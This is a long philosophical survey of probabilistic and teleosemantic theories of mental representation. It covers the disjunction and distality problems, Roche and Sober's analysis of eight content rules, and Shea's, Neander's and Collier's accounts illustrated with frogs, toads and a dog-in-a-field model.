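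Usher's comparison of stimuli implies that the state can't mean "bee", because the bee's probability would have to be higher than the drone fly's, and both are 0.6. When most insects that look like bees are harmless, predators may do better by attacking them anyway, and bees then benefit from looking different. If they evolve to do so, drone flies will set off the state more often than bees do, and on Usher's theory it may come to mean "drone fly". Artiga and Sebastián conclude that these theories make content depend on the wrong facts, since they imply that killing some bees could change what a predator's state means.

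Killing bees has no direct effect on the comparison of stimuli, because it doesn't change how often the predator responds to the bees that remain. If the state occurred on 61% of encounters with bees and 60% of those with drone flies, the comparison would favor bees however rare they were. In the example, "bee" is ruled out by the tie at 0.6, not by the priors. The priors also can't be quite what Artiga and Sebastián intend. They add up to 1, so if they cover every possibility, the state occurs 60% of the time whichever insect is present and makes neither more probable.

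Suppose instead that a bee is present on 4% of occasions and a drone fly on 6%, never both at once, and that nothing else triggers the state. The proportion of errors is the same as before.

| State | Difference | Ratio | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bee | +0.36 | 10 | 0.07 |
| Drone fly | +0.54 | 10 | 0.11 |
| Bee or drone fly | +0.90 | 10 | 0.23 |

On these figures, the charge holds against two of the measures, the difference and mutual information. Drone flies score higher than bees on both only because there are more of them, and if we swapped the two populations, bees would score higher. Population size can also affect Usher's comparison of representations, since a decline in drone flies makes the state better evidence of bees.

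Usher's theory allows some states to be false most of the time. *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics* (Usher 2004) gives the case of a vulnerable animal whose "danger" state is usually a false alarm. Suppose that a predator is near 1% of the time and sets off the state with probability 0.9, that wind moves the grass 50% of the time and sets it off with probability 0.1, that the two never coincide, and that nothing else sets it off. About 85% of the alarms are then due to wind. Usher's theory still correctly implies that the state means "predator", because a predator is more likely than wind to set it off (0.9 against 0.1). The difference measure wrongly picks wind, because the alarm raises the probability of wind by 0.35 and that of a predator by only 0.14. Usher's theory also has an advantage over a threshold on the posterior, which would not allow a state to be false so often.

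Usher can't allow a mimic that triggers the state as reliably as a real bee does. One response is to accept that the state doesn't mean "bee". Rupert is willing to accept a similar result in a case adapted from Peter Godfrey-Smith, in which females can overlook nine out of ten males of their own species and still reproduce. Their "male" state refers to those males even if only one in ten triggers it, as long as no other kind triggers it at a higher rate. If males of a second species trigger it more often, Rupert's rule implies that the state refers to that species, even though mating with them, while harmless, produces no offspring. He answers that the right verdict isn't clear, since the females still have offspring with their own males. He also doubts that animals with fixed responses are a good guide to human thought.

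Artiga and Sebastián reply that we can't explain the females' behaviour, or why they have such a state, unless the state refers to males of their own species. Another suggestion is that the predator's state means "bee-looking thing", which would be true of both insects. They accept that this may be plausible for simple predators but reject it for people, who can think about bees and could do so even if most of the insects they called bees were drone flies.

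### Two things with one state, and two states for one thing

Choosing only the state whose probability is raised most is also a problem when a representation should have disjunctive content. Artiga and Sebastián's example is colour vision. The human eye has three types of cone cell, each of which responds to the total energy it receives over a broad range of wavelengths. Different mixtures of wavelengths can therefore have the same effect on all three, and colours that match in this way are called metamers. If colours are properties of surfaces, as Artiga and Sebastián assume, then a brain state that responds to two metamers, C₁ and C₂, should mean "C₁ or C₂".

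But suppose C₁ sets off the state with probability 0.80 and C₂ with probability 0.79. The state then represents C₁ alone, so anyone who sees C₂ is misperceiving it, however common C₂ is. The ratio for "C₁ or C₂" is an average of the ratios for C₁ and C₂, so it can't be the highest. Averaging was right to exclude "dog or fox", but it shouldn't exclude "C₁ or C₂" here.

Usher's comparison of representations causes the reverse problem. People and animals often represent one thing in several ways at once, which makes them less vulnerable to damage or error. According to one hypothesis in developmental psychology, infants perceive an object's path better when sight and sound give the same information about it, such as when the object passes behind a screen. This seems to require that networks in the visual cortex and the auditory cortex both represent the path. But on Usher's theory, if activity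 in the visual network makes the path 90% probable and activity in the auditory network makes it 85% probable, only the visual network represents the path. And if the visual network were destroyed, the auditory network could begin to represent the path without any change in its own relation to the object.

Requiring both comparisons can also leave a state without any content. Dogs set off MAMMAL more reliably than mammals in general do, because the rate for mammals is an average that includes species that set it off less reliably. So MAMMAL can't represent mammals. It can't represent dogs either, because DOG is better evidence of dogs. In general, a state that responds to a broad category will respond more reliably to some members than to the category as a whole, unless it responds to all of them equally.

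### Allowing near ties

Rupert anticipated some of these difficulties and amended his rule. A term has a disjunctive extension if

- two or more natural kinds have equal or roughly equal success rates for it,
- no other kind has a substantially higher success rate, and
- there is a substantial gap between this group and the kinds below it.

He has in mind cases such as jade, a name that covers two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. The amendment also helps with typical tigers, because if their success rate is close to that of tigers in general, "tiger" refers to all of them. If someone thinks "mammal" whenever they see a tiger, tigers may have as high a success rate as mammals, but the set of things that are tigers or mammals is just the set of mammals. The same reasoning removes the irrelevant coins, because "dog", "dog and heads" and "dog and tails" all have a ratio of 6.59, and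 together they cover exactly the cases in which a dog is there.

Weissglass also allows ties, in which case the content is the disjunction of the tied events. Since exact ties must be rare in nature, Weissglass includes any event that falls within the highest-ranked event's margin of measurement error. Artiga and Sebastián point out that a similar change to Usher's comparison of representations would let two networks represent the same path.

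But we now have to say how close is close enough, which again requires an arbitrary threshold. Rupert suggests in passing that tests of statistical significance could determine whether one success rate is really higher than another. This would make content depend on how much experience someone has had. With success rates of 0.80 and 0.79, the gap between the two metamers becomes significant at the usual 5% level once a person has seen each colour about 12,500 times. At that point a state that meant "C₁ or C₂" would start to mean "C₁", although the person's eyes and the colours hadn't changed.

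No margin is right for every case, either. Artiga and Sebastián note that the different things an ambiguous state refers to may set it off at quite different rates, so a narrow margin leaves some of them out. And near-equal rates don't guarantee a shared content. Bees and drone flies both set off the predator's state 60% of the time, so under the amended rule the state means "bee or drone fly", and a predator that avoids a harmless drone fly has not misrepresented it.

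Heemskerk regards ties as harmless unless they prevent us from explaining what the animal can do. If several items share the same mutual information with a state, they all belong to its "content profile". Heemskerk also gives little weight to intuitions about what a state means. This is reasonable for the metamers, since we lose nothing by saying that a person sees one of two colours that look the same. It is less convincing for the predator, where the tie spoils the explanation we wanted to give, that the predator avoids the drone fly because it mistakes it for a bee.

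The metamers could have exactly the same statistics as the insects, with each colour triggering the visual state 60% of the time and one appearing 1.5 times as often as the other. No rule that uses only these probabilities could then make the predator's state mean "bee" and the visual state mean "C₁ or C₂".

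## Why purely probabilistic rules fail on disjunction and distality together

The measures that rank states by how much R raises their probability differ in how they rank "dog or fox", but in the running model none of them ranks the dog above the pattern on the retina. Roche and Sober proved in *Synthese* (online in 2019, in print in 2021) that nearly every rule of this kind never ranks the dog above the pattern, whatever the numbers. They also proved that the one simple rule that can rank the dog above the pattern always ranks "dog or fox" above the dog.

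### Two tests

They discuss what they call purely probabilistic causal theories of perceptual belief. Such a theory determines a belief's content solely from a list of propositions about things that can cause the belief and a probability distribution over the belief and those propositions. These probabilities can't be degrees of belief, because degrees of belief already have contents, which the theory is supposed to explain. The probabilities must be objective in some sense, though nobody needs to know their values.

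For the disjunction test, suppose that the content of R is X, Y or "X or Y". A theory passes if there is at least one probability distribution on which it gives R the content X and neither of the others, and on which

- X and Y never occur together, and sometimes neither occurs, and
- R sometimes occurs with X and sometimes with Y.

The last condition makes room for error, because R is false when it represents X and occurs with Y.

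For the distality test, suppose that a remote cause M leads to X, X leads to a near cause N, and N leads to R. In the running model, these are the open gate, the dog, the pattern and the visual state. A theory passes if there is at least one distribution on which it gives R the content X and neither M nor N, and on which

- each link raises the probability of every later link, and
- N screens off X and M from R, and X screens off M from both N and R.

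Roche and Sober call the demand that a theory pass both tests "the hard problem". This demand is weak because a theory may pass each test on a different distribution, and neither distribution has to resemble anything in nature. A theory that fails the distality test never gives R "dog" as its only content when the chain from the gate to R meets these conditions, though it may give R "dog" along with other contents.

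### Eight rules and their combinations

Roche and Sober apply the tests to eight rules. Each rule states when, and only when, R represents X.

| Rule | R represents X if and only if | Disjunction test | Distality test |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | R makes X certain | Fails | Fails |
| T2 | X makes R certain | Passes | Fails |
| T3 | R raises the probability of X | Passes | Fails |
| T4 | X raises the probability of R | Passes | Fails |
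| T5 | X is more probable given R than any other candidate is | Fails | Passes |
| T6 | R is more probable given X than given any other candidate | Passes | Fails |
| T7 | R raises the probability of X more than that of any other candidate | Passes | Fails |
| T8 | X raises the probability of R more than any other candidate does | Passes | Fails |

T1 is close to Dretske's definition of information, and T6 is Rupert's rule without the restriction to natural kinds. T3 and T4 are equivalent because probability raising is symmetric, so Roche and Sober count them as one theory. In T7 and T8, they measure the increase in probability as a difference rather than a ratio, because with the ratio both rules would give the same verdicts as T6.

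T8, which they treat as a separate theory on the difference measure, always agrees with T6. It compares Pr(R | X) − Pr(R) with Pr(R | Y) − Pr(R), and subtracting the same number from every candidate's score can't change which score is highest. There are therefore six different rules rather than seven.

Roche and Sober build hybrids by joining two or more of the conditions, either all with "and" or all with "or". Seven conditions give 120 hybrids of each sort, or 240 in all. If T6 and T8 are merged, there are 57 of each sort, or 114 in all. None of the hybrids passes both tests.

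The six rules that pass the disjunction test all pass it on the same distribution, described earlier, in which R is strong evidence against Y. In that distribution, X always produces R, while Y produces it only about 15% of the time.

### Why the highest posterior goes to "X or Y"

T5 fails the disjunction test because it selects "X or Y" on every distribution the test allows. X entails "X or Y", and the test requires that R sometimes occur with Y, so "X or Y" is more probable than X given R. T1 fails similarly, because R doesn't make X certain if it sometimes occurs with Y.

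T5 can pass the distality test, but only in unusual circumstances. The dog has a higher posterior than the pattern if R occurs more often with a dog and no pattern than with a pattern and no dog. In the field, R occurs with a pattern and no dog on about 3.3% of all occasions and with a dog and no pattern on only 0.01%, so T5 selects the pattern.

Now suppose that only dogs ever produce the pattern. R then never occurs with a pattern and no dog, but it sometimes misfires when a dog is present and hasn't produced the pattern. The posterior probabilities are 0.900 for the dog, 0.899 for the pattern, and 0.556 for the open gate, so T5 selects the dog. The distribution that Roche and Sober use works the same way. The dog ranks first only because R sometimes misfires while a dog happens to be present, which is a poor reason for R to be about dogs. T5 would still rank "dog or fox" above "dog", because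 R sometimes misfires when a fox is present.

### Why the nearest cause wins

The other rules fail the distality test because the nearest cause screens off the rest. For T6, R depends only on the pattern, so Pr(R | D), which is 0.811, is an average of the probabilities of R with and without the pattern (0.9 and 0.01). An average can't exceed the larger of the two numbers, and it is lower than that number unless dogs always produce the pattern. So the pattern always makes R more probable than the dog does, and T6 and T8 select the pattern. T2 can't select the dog either, because it requires Pr(R | D) to be 1. (The test leaves out the case in which dogs always produce the pattern. There the two would tie, and T6, which requires a single winner, would give R neither content.)

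T7 concerns how much R raises the probabilities of its causes. Screening off works in both directions, so once we know whether the pattern is there, R tells us nothing more about the dog. The chain formula therefore applies in reverse:

Pr(D | R) − Pr(D) = (Pr(C | R) − Pr(C)) × (Pr(D | C) − Pr(D | not-C)).

In the running model this is 0.802 × 0.697, or 0.559. Unless dogs and patterns always go together, the last factor is less than 1, so the dog's increase is smaller than the pattern's. Roche and Sober's appendix gives a longer proof of the same inequality.

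T1 fails because a dog can't be certain given R unless the pattern is too. If R sometimes occurred without the pattern, it would do so at the same rate whether or not a dog was there, so a dog would not be certain given R. T3 and T4 fail because they count every link in the chain as a content of R.

The next table shows what each comparison selects in the field, among the pattern, the dog, "dog or fox" and the open gate.

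| Quantity | Pattern | Dog | Dog or fox | Gate open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the state given R (T5) | 0.929 | 0.659 | 0.808 | 0.449 |
| Probability of R given the state (T6) | 0.900 | 0.811 | 0.663 | 0.276 |
| Increase in the state's probability (T7) | 0.802 | 0.559 | 0.658 | 0.249 |
| Increase in R's probability (T8) | 0.777 | 0.688 | 0.540 | 0.153 |

The pattern is highest in every row. Without it, "dog" would win by T6 and T8, and "dog or fox" by T5 and T7.

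T5 and T6 each pass the test that the other fails, but combining them doesn't produce a rule that passes both. "T5 and T6" requires X to have a higher posterior than "X or Y", which never happens. "T5 or T6" accepts "X or Y" because of T5 and the nearest cause because of T6. The same reasoning covers nearly all the hybrids, because joining conditions with "and" can't admit a content that one of them rejects, and joining them with "or" can't exclude a content that one of them accepts. Roche and Sober check the remaining combinations one at a time.

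### The fusiform face area

Artiga and Sebastián had already raised the distality problem with an example from neuroscience. Neuroscientists usually think that the fusiform face area, a region of the visual brain, represents faces. Suppose that a network in this region fires strongly when a person sees a face, and that a face is the thing most likely to be present when it fires. Signals from the eye reach this region through the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain. The network's firing will normally depend more strongly on activity in the thalamus than on the face, so a maximal-raising rule implies that the network represents thalamic activity.

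Roche and Sober object that Artiga and Sebastián assert this without an argument, and they supply a proof themselves. The proof applies only if the description of the thalamus is detailed enough to screen off the face. Many of the same thalamic neurons are active when a person looks at a car, so their activity alone doesn't settle whether the network will fire, and a face may make firing more probable than that activity does. The stronger rival to the face is a particular pattern of thalamic activity that makes the network fire, or the disjunction of all such patterns.

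This matters for a reply that draws on perceptual constancy, our tendency to see an object as having the same size or colour in different conditions. An object's colour looks much the same in sunshine and indoors, although the light it reflects to the eye can differ in intensity by a factor of more than a thousand. In *Can Informational Theories account for Metarepresentation?*, Sebastián and Artiga consider a brain state that occurs when a person sees a moving red object. Under three kinds of lighting, the object might produce three different earlier states, each of which leads to that brain state. The brain state might then seem to correlate better with the object than with any one of the earlier states. They reply that it still correlates at least as well with the disjunction of the three. Roche and Sober give a similar answer to a referee who suggested that a belief might correlate with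 one object but many retinal states.

The running model shows how the two problems combine. We can divide the pattern C into three equally common patterns, for large, medium and small images, each of which produces R 90% of the time. R raises the probability of each from 0.042 to 0.310, so the dog now ranks above each pattern by T5 and T7. But those rules favour disjunctions, and the disjunction of the three patterns is C, which ranks above the dog. T6 doesn't favour disjunctions, but it ranks each of the three patterns above the dog, because each makes R 0.9 probable and the dog makes it only 0.811 probable. So in the field, a near cause ranks above the dog whether or not the rule favours disjunctions.

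Even if we had a good reason to exclude brain states, Artiga and Sebastián think "face-looking thing" would remain a rival to "face". A defender of the maximal-raising rule could insist that a state that means "face" must depend more on faces than on things that look like faces. Artiga and Sebastián doubt this, because we recognise faces by detecting things that look like faces, and we detect those by their features. The state is likely to depend more strongly on each step closer to the brain.

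### Excluding causes inside the nervous system

Eliasmith (2005), in *Neurosemantics and Categories*, grants that his own rule of choosing the causes on which a state depends most leads to "a kind of solipsism", because a neural state probably depends most on another neural state that passes energy to it. He regards the problem as artificial because a theory of representation describes how a system relates to what it represents. He has already defined the system as the complete nervous system, so he applies the rule only to causes outside it. To exclude internal causes, he requires that a referent not "fall under the computational description", by which he means his account of how neurons encode and transform signals.

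Sebastián and Artiga call the clause ad hoc because it seems to serve only to remove cases that the theory gets wrong. Eliasmith gives a reason for it, but the reason assumes that what a nervous system represents lies outside it. This is false if some brain states represent others. According to higher-order theories of consciousness, for example, a person consciously sees red only if the brain represents its own state of seeing red, perhaps in the prefrontal cortex. Those theories may be wrong, but a definition of representation shouldn't rule them out without evidence.

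They also raise the circularity charge described earlier, that we can't identify the brain's computations without knowing what its states represent. The charge has some force even if Eliasmith replies that his computational description covers only the behaviour of neurons, because he takes that description from his theory of neural representation.

The clause also excludes too little. If C is a pattern of light falling on the retina, it lies outside the nervous system and still scores higher than the dog on every measure. Roche and Sober distinguish the distality problem from the problem of solipsism. A theory avoids solipsism if it allows beliefs about things outside the believer's mind, but it solves the distality problem only if it also allows beliefs about things outside the believer's body. Eliasmith's clause avoids solipsism but doesn't solve the distality problem.

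Artiga and Sebastián describe a dilemma for Rupert's restriction to natural kinds. If light or certain neural states count as natural kinds, they remain candidates for what a mental term refers to, and his theory selects them over the face. If they don't count, his theory implies that no simple mental term refers to them, although some of our mental states do represent such things. Rupert defines natural kinds broadly, so he probably has to accept that they remain candidates.

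Heemskerk also restricts contents to items in the environment. He has a better reason to do so, because the abilities he concentrates on, such as recognising a face, involve something outside the body, and content is supposed to explain them. But the light that reaches the eye is also in the environment, so he still has to use the system's function to limit the candidates.

Probabilistic rules can also select a cause that is too remote, so excluding near causes can't fully solve the problem. Sebastián and Artiga imagine a state whose content is that the person's "red" state has occurred. The "red" state usually triggers this second state, but some other stimulus can trigger it directly, and in this environment that stimulus often accompanies red things. The second state therefore sometimes occurs when a red thing is present but the "red" state has not occurred. Red things may then make the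 second state more probable than the "red" state does, so a rule like T6 would imply that it represents red things. Roche and Sober's proof doesn't apply to this case, because the "red" state doesn't screen off red things.

### Correlation, mutual information and an odd measure

Roche and Sober look for ways to rescue the purely probabilistic approach. One is to weaken the eight rules, so that each gives only a sufficient condition for R to represent X, or only a necessary one. A sufficient condition can't exclude any content, so the sufficient-condition versions all fail both tests. A necessary condition can exclude contents, and if it excludes two of the three candidates, the remaining one must be the content. But the necessary-condition versions pass and fail exactly the same tests as the original rules.

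Another way is to use correlation in the statistician's sense. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, who made the disjunction problem famous, wrote in 1984 that a state correlates better with "S or T" than with either S or T. By correlation he meant the probability of a cause given the state, as in T5. Statisticians mean something else. If a state has a probability of 0.999 beforehand and 0.990 given R, it is very probable given R but negatively correlated with it. For two propositions, Pearson's correlation coefficient is

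r(X, R) = [Pr(X and R) − Pr(X) × Pr(R)] / √[Pr(X) × Pr(not-X) × Pr(R) × Pr(not-R)].

In the running model, the correlation coefficient is 0.698 for "dog" and 0.690 for "dog or fox", so a rule that chooses the state with the highest correlation narrowly favors "dog" over the disjunction. But the coefficient for the pattern is 0.902, so the rule chooses the pattern instead. Roche and Sober prove that the nearest cause always has the highest correlation when it screens off the others.

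They also try mutual information, which averages the log ratio over all combinations of values. Their rule T10 first selects the partition that shares the most mutual information with whether R occurs, then the member of that partition with the highest log ratio. In the running model, T10 selects the partition "dog, fox or neither" over "dog or fox, or neither" (0.265 bits against 0.244), and then correctly selects the dog. But whether the pattern is present shares 0.408 bits with R, while whether a dog is present shares only 0.224. The data processing inequality implies that if dogs affect R only through the pattern, R can't carry more information about dogs than about the pattern.

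Changing the measure of support in T7 rarely helps either. The proof that T7 fails the distality test extends to every measure that obeys the weak law of likelihood, including the difference, the ratio and the likelihood ratio. According to this law, R supports X more than Y if R is more probable given X than given Y, and less probable without X than without Y. R therefore supports the pattern more than the dog, since the probability of R is 0.9 given the pattern and 0.811 given the dog, and 0.01 without the pattern and 0.047 without the dog.

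Roche and Sober did find a measure that doesn't obey it. Their rule T11 selects the state for which

Pr(X | R)² − Pr(X)²

is highest, and it passes both tests. It can do so because this quantity equals the difference measure multiplied by the sum of the posterior and the prior, so it favours states that were already fairly probable. On the distribution they use for the distality test, R raises the probability of the near cause by more than that of X (0.481 against 0.424), but X is the more common of the two, and it wins by 0.393 to 0.377.

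T11 has little else to recommend it. Roche and Sober call it strange-looking and see no reason to square the probabilities rather than cube them. It also fails a stricter disjunction test, which adds the requirement that X and Y each raise the probability of R, as the dog and the fox both do. The score for "X or Y" is then the sum of the scores for X and Y, plus

2 × [Pr(X | R) × Pr(Y | R) − Pr(X) × Pr(Y)].

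All three amounts are positive, so "X or Y" always scores higher than X alone. T3 and T7 also fail the stricter test. In the field, T11 gives 0.847 to the pattern, 0.630 to "dog or fox" and 0.425 to the dog.

### How far the result reaches

The proofs cover the rules that Roche and Sober examined and some families of similar rules, but not every way of calculating a content from probabilities. A less peculiar rule than T11 also passes the tests. If one candidate entails another and makes R more probable than the other does, the rule removes the other. It then selects the remaining candidate with the highest posterior. In the field, "dog" entails "dog or fox" and makes R more probable (0.811 against 0.663), so the rule removes "dog or fox" and selects the dog over the fox. If only dogs produce the pattern, no link in the chain entails another, and the dog has the highest posterior, as it did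 with T5. The rule therefore passes both tests and the stricter disjunction test. It isn't one of the 240 hybrids, because it applies its conditions one after the other.

This rule isn't a good theory of content either, even though it passes. It selects the pattern in the ordinary field, where other things also produce the pattern. If the list includes "dog in full view", which entails "dog" and makes R more probable, the rule removes "dog" altogether.

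A failure counts for much more, provided the near cause is on the list of candidates and screens off the others. Strict screening off is plausible for vision if we describe the retina in enough detail, but less so when a cause reaches the brain by several routes. A theory that removes the near cause from the list, as Eliasmith's does, can escape the proof, but it then relies on something other than probability.

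Roche and Sober don't conclude that the approach is hopeless. They compare it to adaptationism, the programme in biology that explains organisms' traits by natural selection, which nobody would abandon for failing to explain a particular trait. The comparison is generous to the approach, because adaptationists have many successful explanations to set against their failures, whereas the rules that pass Roche and Sober's tests give the wrong content in a simple case like the dog in the field.

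Artiga and Sebastián suggest adding the notion of function, because a state could have the function of representing a face even if it depends more strongly on events closer to the brain. However, they note that if states generally depend most on their nearest causes but represent more remote ones, it becomes unclear what information contributes to a theory of representation.

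## Adding function or use to fix content

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why natural selection favoured hearts. Pumping is therefore the heart's function, and the noise is a side effect. A diseased heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping, so a thing can fail to perform its function, which a theory of error needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* surveys teleosemantic theories, which make a representation's content depend on the functions of the systems that produce or use it.

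Artiga's *Teleosemantics, Infotel-semantics and Circularity* describes the standard version, which is close to Millikan's. A representation passes from a producer to a user, and its content is the condition that explains why users acted successfully on it in the past. This definition doesn't use probability. For example, when a white-browed scrubwren, a small bird, notices a predator approaching, it trills, and the scrubwrens that hear it flee. Fleeing helped them only when there was danger and otherwise wasted energy, so the trill means that there is danger.

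### Shea's first theory

Shea added information in 2007 to answer an objection that Peter Godfrey-Smith had raised. We explain why John's trip to the fridge got him a beer by saying that he truly believed there was one in it. But if a belief's content is by definition the condition under which acting on it succeeds, this explanation seems as empty as saying that a pill sends people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". Shea thought the explanation would have substance if content also required a connection with the world that we could specify without mentioning success. As Artiga sets out his account, R represents C if

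1. R is one of a range of states by which a producer and a user cooperate,
2. R carries the correlational information that C obtains,
3. the fact that Rs carried this information helps to explain, in evolutionary terms, why the system exists, and
4. C is the condition that explains the evolutionary success of the behaviour that R prompts.

Suppose the animal in the running model flees whenever R occurs, dogs kill its kind, and foxes are harmless to it. The dog, the fox, the retinal pattern and the open gate all meet condition 2. But fleeing helped the animal's ancestors only when a dog was there, so only the dog meets condition 4.

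Artiga argues that the standard theory can answer the circularity objection on its own, and that if it can't, Shea's version probably can't either. The second claim has some force, because condition 4 still ties content to success by definition. But the informational conditions do add something, because if R represents a dog, R correlates with dogs for a reason, and that is a fact about R and dogs rather than about success.

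### A task and the correlations that explain it

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, drops the requirement of a separate producer and user, since a brain has so many interconnected parts that it is hard to find one user for each state. He starts instead from what the whole system achieves. An outcome is one of a system's *task functions* if

- the system produces it robustly, from a range of starting points and in a range of conditions, and
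- either a designer intended the system to produce it, or producing it in the past helped to establish the behaviour through natural selection, learning from feedback or the organism's own survival. Shea calls this "stabilization".

Shea's account still starts from correlational information, though a state can now carry it by lowering a condition's probability as well as by raising it. Shea ties content to the region in which the behaviour became established, without trying to identify one correct region for measuring the probabilities. If the animal's flight response evolved in the field, taking the animal to the boarding kennel changes how probable R makes a dog or a fox, but the move alone doesn't change what R represents.

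The content of a representation R is the condition whose correlation with R plays an *unmediated* role in explaining how the system performs its task functions. The role is mediated if the explanation also needs a correlation between that condition and another one.

Shea illustrates this with a machine that moves along a workbench and stops at a power source. An internal register, r, rises and falls with the machine's position. The machine subtracts r from a level corresponding to the source's location and sets its speed by the result, so it reaches the source wherever it starts, and recharging there keeps it running. The register also correlates with activity in the machine's sensors, but that correlation helps explain how the machine reaches the source only because sensor activity correlates with position. The correlation between r and position helps explain this directly, so r represents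 position.

### Sorting objects into boxes

One of Shea's cases from cognitive science is ALCOVE, a neural network model of categorization that John Kruschke published in 1992. Its input nodes respond to perceptual features such as size and brightness, its middle-layer nodes to particular objects, and its output nodes to whether an object belongs to category A or B. Suppose someone has trained the network to put objects of each category into the right box, by keeping connections that led to correct sorting and replacing those that led to mistakes. Putting category A objects into box A is then a task function.

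When one of the middle nodes becomes active, it raises the probability of at least six things. Shea lists them from the strongest correlation to the weakest, with the last two equal:

1. the input nodes are active in a certain pattern;
2. the object has the visual features of a particular object, exemplar 1;
3. the object is exemplar 1;
4. the object has the visual features typical of category A;
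5. the object belongs to category A;
6. the object will end up in box A.

Shea rejects the strongest correlation first. The pattern of input activity matters to sorting only because it correlates with features of the object, so its role is mediated, like that of the machine's sensors. He rejects 2 because the input nodes already register features, so combining 2 with the correlations of the other layers gives a less explanatory set. He rejects 4 for the same reason. He rejects 5 because the output layer registers the category, and if the middle layer did so too, we would overlook a step that the network uses to get there. Box A also belongs to the output layer. This leaves 3, on which the network identifies the object and then its category.

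The choice between exemplar 1 and category A as the node's content is the least secure. Shea has a practical test for content, which he regards as fallible. The right correlation is probably the one whose strengthening would most improve performance and whose weakening would most damage it. The test does not settle this case, because the network still sorts correctly if it confuses two objects that both belong in box A. Making the node a better sign of exemplar 1 would therefore improve the sorting as much as making it a better sign of category A.

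The test does give a result in the running model. If the animal's task is to run when there is a dog and stay put when there isn't, and the two kinds of mistake count equally, it currently makes 61 mistakes per 1,000 occasions, staying put 19 times when there is a dog and running 42 times when there isn't. The table shows how many it would make if R occurred exactly when some other state obtained.

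| R occurs exactly when | Mistakes per 1,000 occasions |
|---|---|
| A dog is there | 0 |
| Pattern C is on the retina | 47 |
| A dog or a fox is there | 50 |
| A dog is in full view | 50 |
| A dog is there and a coin lands heads | 50 |
| The gate is open | 180 |
| A dog is there or a coin lands heads | 450 |

The pattern scored higher than the dog on every probabilistic measure, but it does worse here because a brain that registered the pattern perfectly would still mistake some foxes for dogs. The dog's success depends on the task. If foxes also killed these animals, "dog or fox" would score 0 and "dog" would score 50, as they should.

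Function doesn't remove every unwanted addition, since "A dog is there and the Earth has a moon" also scores 0. To exclude such additions, Shea relies on a principle about explanation. He limits the test to natural properties because, he argues, contrived ones are poor candidates for causal explanations.

### What Shea leaves undetermined

In his chapter on indeterminacy, Shea discusses a common philosophical example, the frog that shoots out its tongue when a cell in its retina fires. The cell usually fires because of a passing fly, but a pellet on a wire will also trigger it. Jerry Fodor argued that if flies and little black things had always coincided in the frog's past, natural selection could not have favoured catching one rather than the other. Shea replies that selection is a causal process, and that frogs survived because what they swallowed was nutritious, not because it was small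 and black.

"Something that promotes fitness" is a poor candidate for the content because it only restates the fact we want to explain. Causal explanations don't list every background condition, so the content doesn't include normal gravity. Each cell directs the tongue to a different place, so "a fly at this location" explains more than "a fly somewhere nearby". Even if only three species of fly had ever fed the frog's ancestors, "one of these three species" would be a poor candidate, since the cell correlates with each species only because each is a kind of fly.

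Shea accepts that two candidates remain, "fly" and "flying nutritious object", and that it is unsettled whether "fly" covers only true flies or other flying invertebrates too. He suggests that the cell represents something "flyish", and thinks we should expect no more precision from a mechanism with so few parts. More complex systems allow less freedom in assigning content. In a task where an animal judges either the colour or the motion of a cloud of dots, one brain state might represent that most dots are red or that the display is predominantly red. Another state, which registers what the animal will get a reward for, has two corresponding candidates. We can choose either candidate for the first state, but we must then choose the matching one for the second, because mismatched contents would not explain the animal's choices.

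This much indeterminacy is only a limited problem. A pellet is neither a fly nor nutritious, so a frog that snaps at one is mistaken on every remaining reading. But there is no fact about whether the frog is mistaken when it snaps at a fly that would poison it. Not everyone finds this indeterminacy acceptable. According to *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, the consensus is that none of the many attempts to solve the frog problem, including Shea's book, is convincing.

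### Being caused by something or covarying with it

Teleosemantic theories that use information can also differ on what information is. Karen Neander held that a perceptual state represents F if and only if it has the function of being *caused* by F. In *Seeing Past Causes*, Collier (2018) defends a probabilistic version, on which the state represents F if and only if it has the function of *covarying* with F.

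Neander's and Collier's theories give different results for toads. When something worm-shaped enters a toad's view, cells known as T5.2 fire in its optic tectum, a visual area of the brain, and the toad tries to catch the object. The cells also fire for the red earthworm *Eisenia foetida*, which toads find distasteful and which isn't their prey. Being worm-shaped causes the cells to fire, but being prey does not, so on Neander's theory the cells represent only "wormy". Prey is also more probable when the cells fire, and selection favoured the cells partly because they covary with prey, so on Collier's theory they represent both "wormy" and "prey".

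Neander defends her result by pointing to what vision scientists want to explain. T5.2 cells receive excitation from one group of cells and inhibition from another, and the balance makes them respond to worm-like shapes. "Wormy" fits this account of the processing, since it covers the red earthworm, but "prey" doesn't fit it. She also argues that a frog's detector hasn't malfunctioned when the frog snaps at a pellet, so we shouldn't call the snap an error.

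Shea thinks both arguments misunderstand what content is for. A toad that moves to a place full of small dark things that aren't flies will go hungry, and the natural explanation is that it keeps taking them for food. We can't give this explanation if the toad represents only what its eyes can distinguish. A detector can also work properly in an environment unlike the one in which it evolved. Shea adds that Neander needs a special principle to rule out contents about what happens at the retina.

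Paul Pietroski's story of the kimus and the snorfs sharpens the disagreement. Kimus are imaginary creatures that climb hills at dusk because the red of the sun attracts them, and so they avoid the snorfs, which hunt in the valleys. No living kimu has ever responded to a snorf. Pietroski thinks kimus obviously represent red things. Shea's theory requires correlation, not causation, so if kimus are simple enough for it to apply, their state represents the snorf-free direction. Shea gives little weight to intuitions about such cases, which seems reasonable, since Pietroski's readers probably imagine that kimus consciously see red.

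### Several contents for several purposes

Neander objects that the probabilistic version gives the toad's T5.2 cells two contents, "wormy" and "prey". Collier replies that "wormy" explains how the toad's visual system processes its input, while "prey" explains why the toad's behaviour is appropriate, since lunging at something makes sense only if it is food. The vision scientist David Marr distinguished explanations of the steps in a computation from explanations of its goal, and Collier assigns "wormy" to the steps and "prey" to the goal.

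Tying content to explanatory aims allows several contents without allowing everything on the long list. When a red earthworm sets off the cells, the toad is right that the thing is wormy and wrong that it is prey. These verdicts are consistent as long as we say which question we are asking. But the defence works only if there are few legitimate questions. A physiologist might want to explain how the cells respond to the pattern on the retina, and the cells plausibly also have the function of covarying with that pattern. Without a limit on explanatory aims, the list could grow again.

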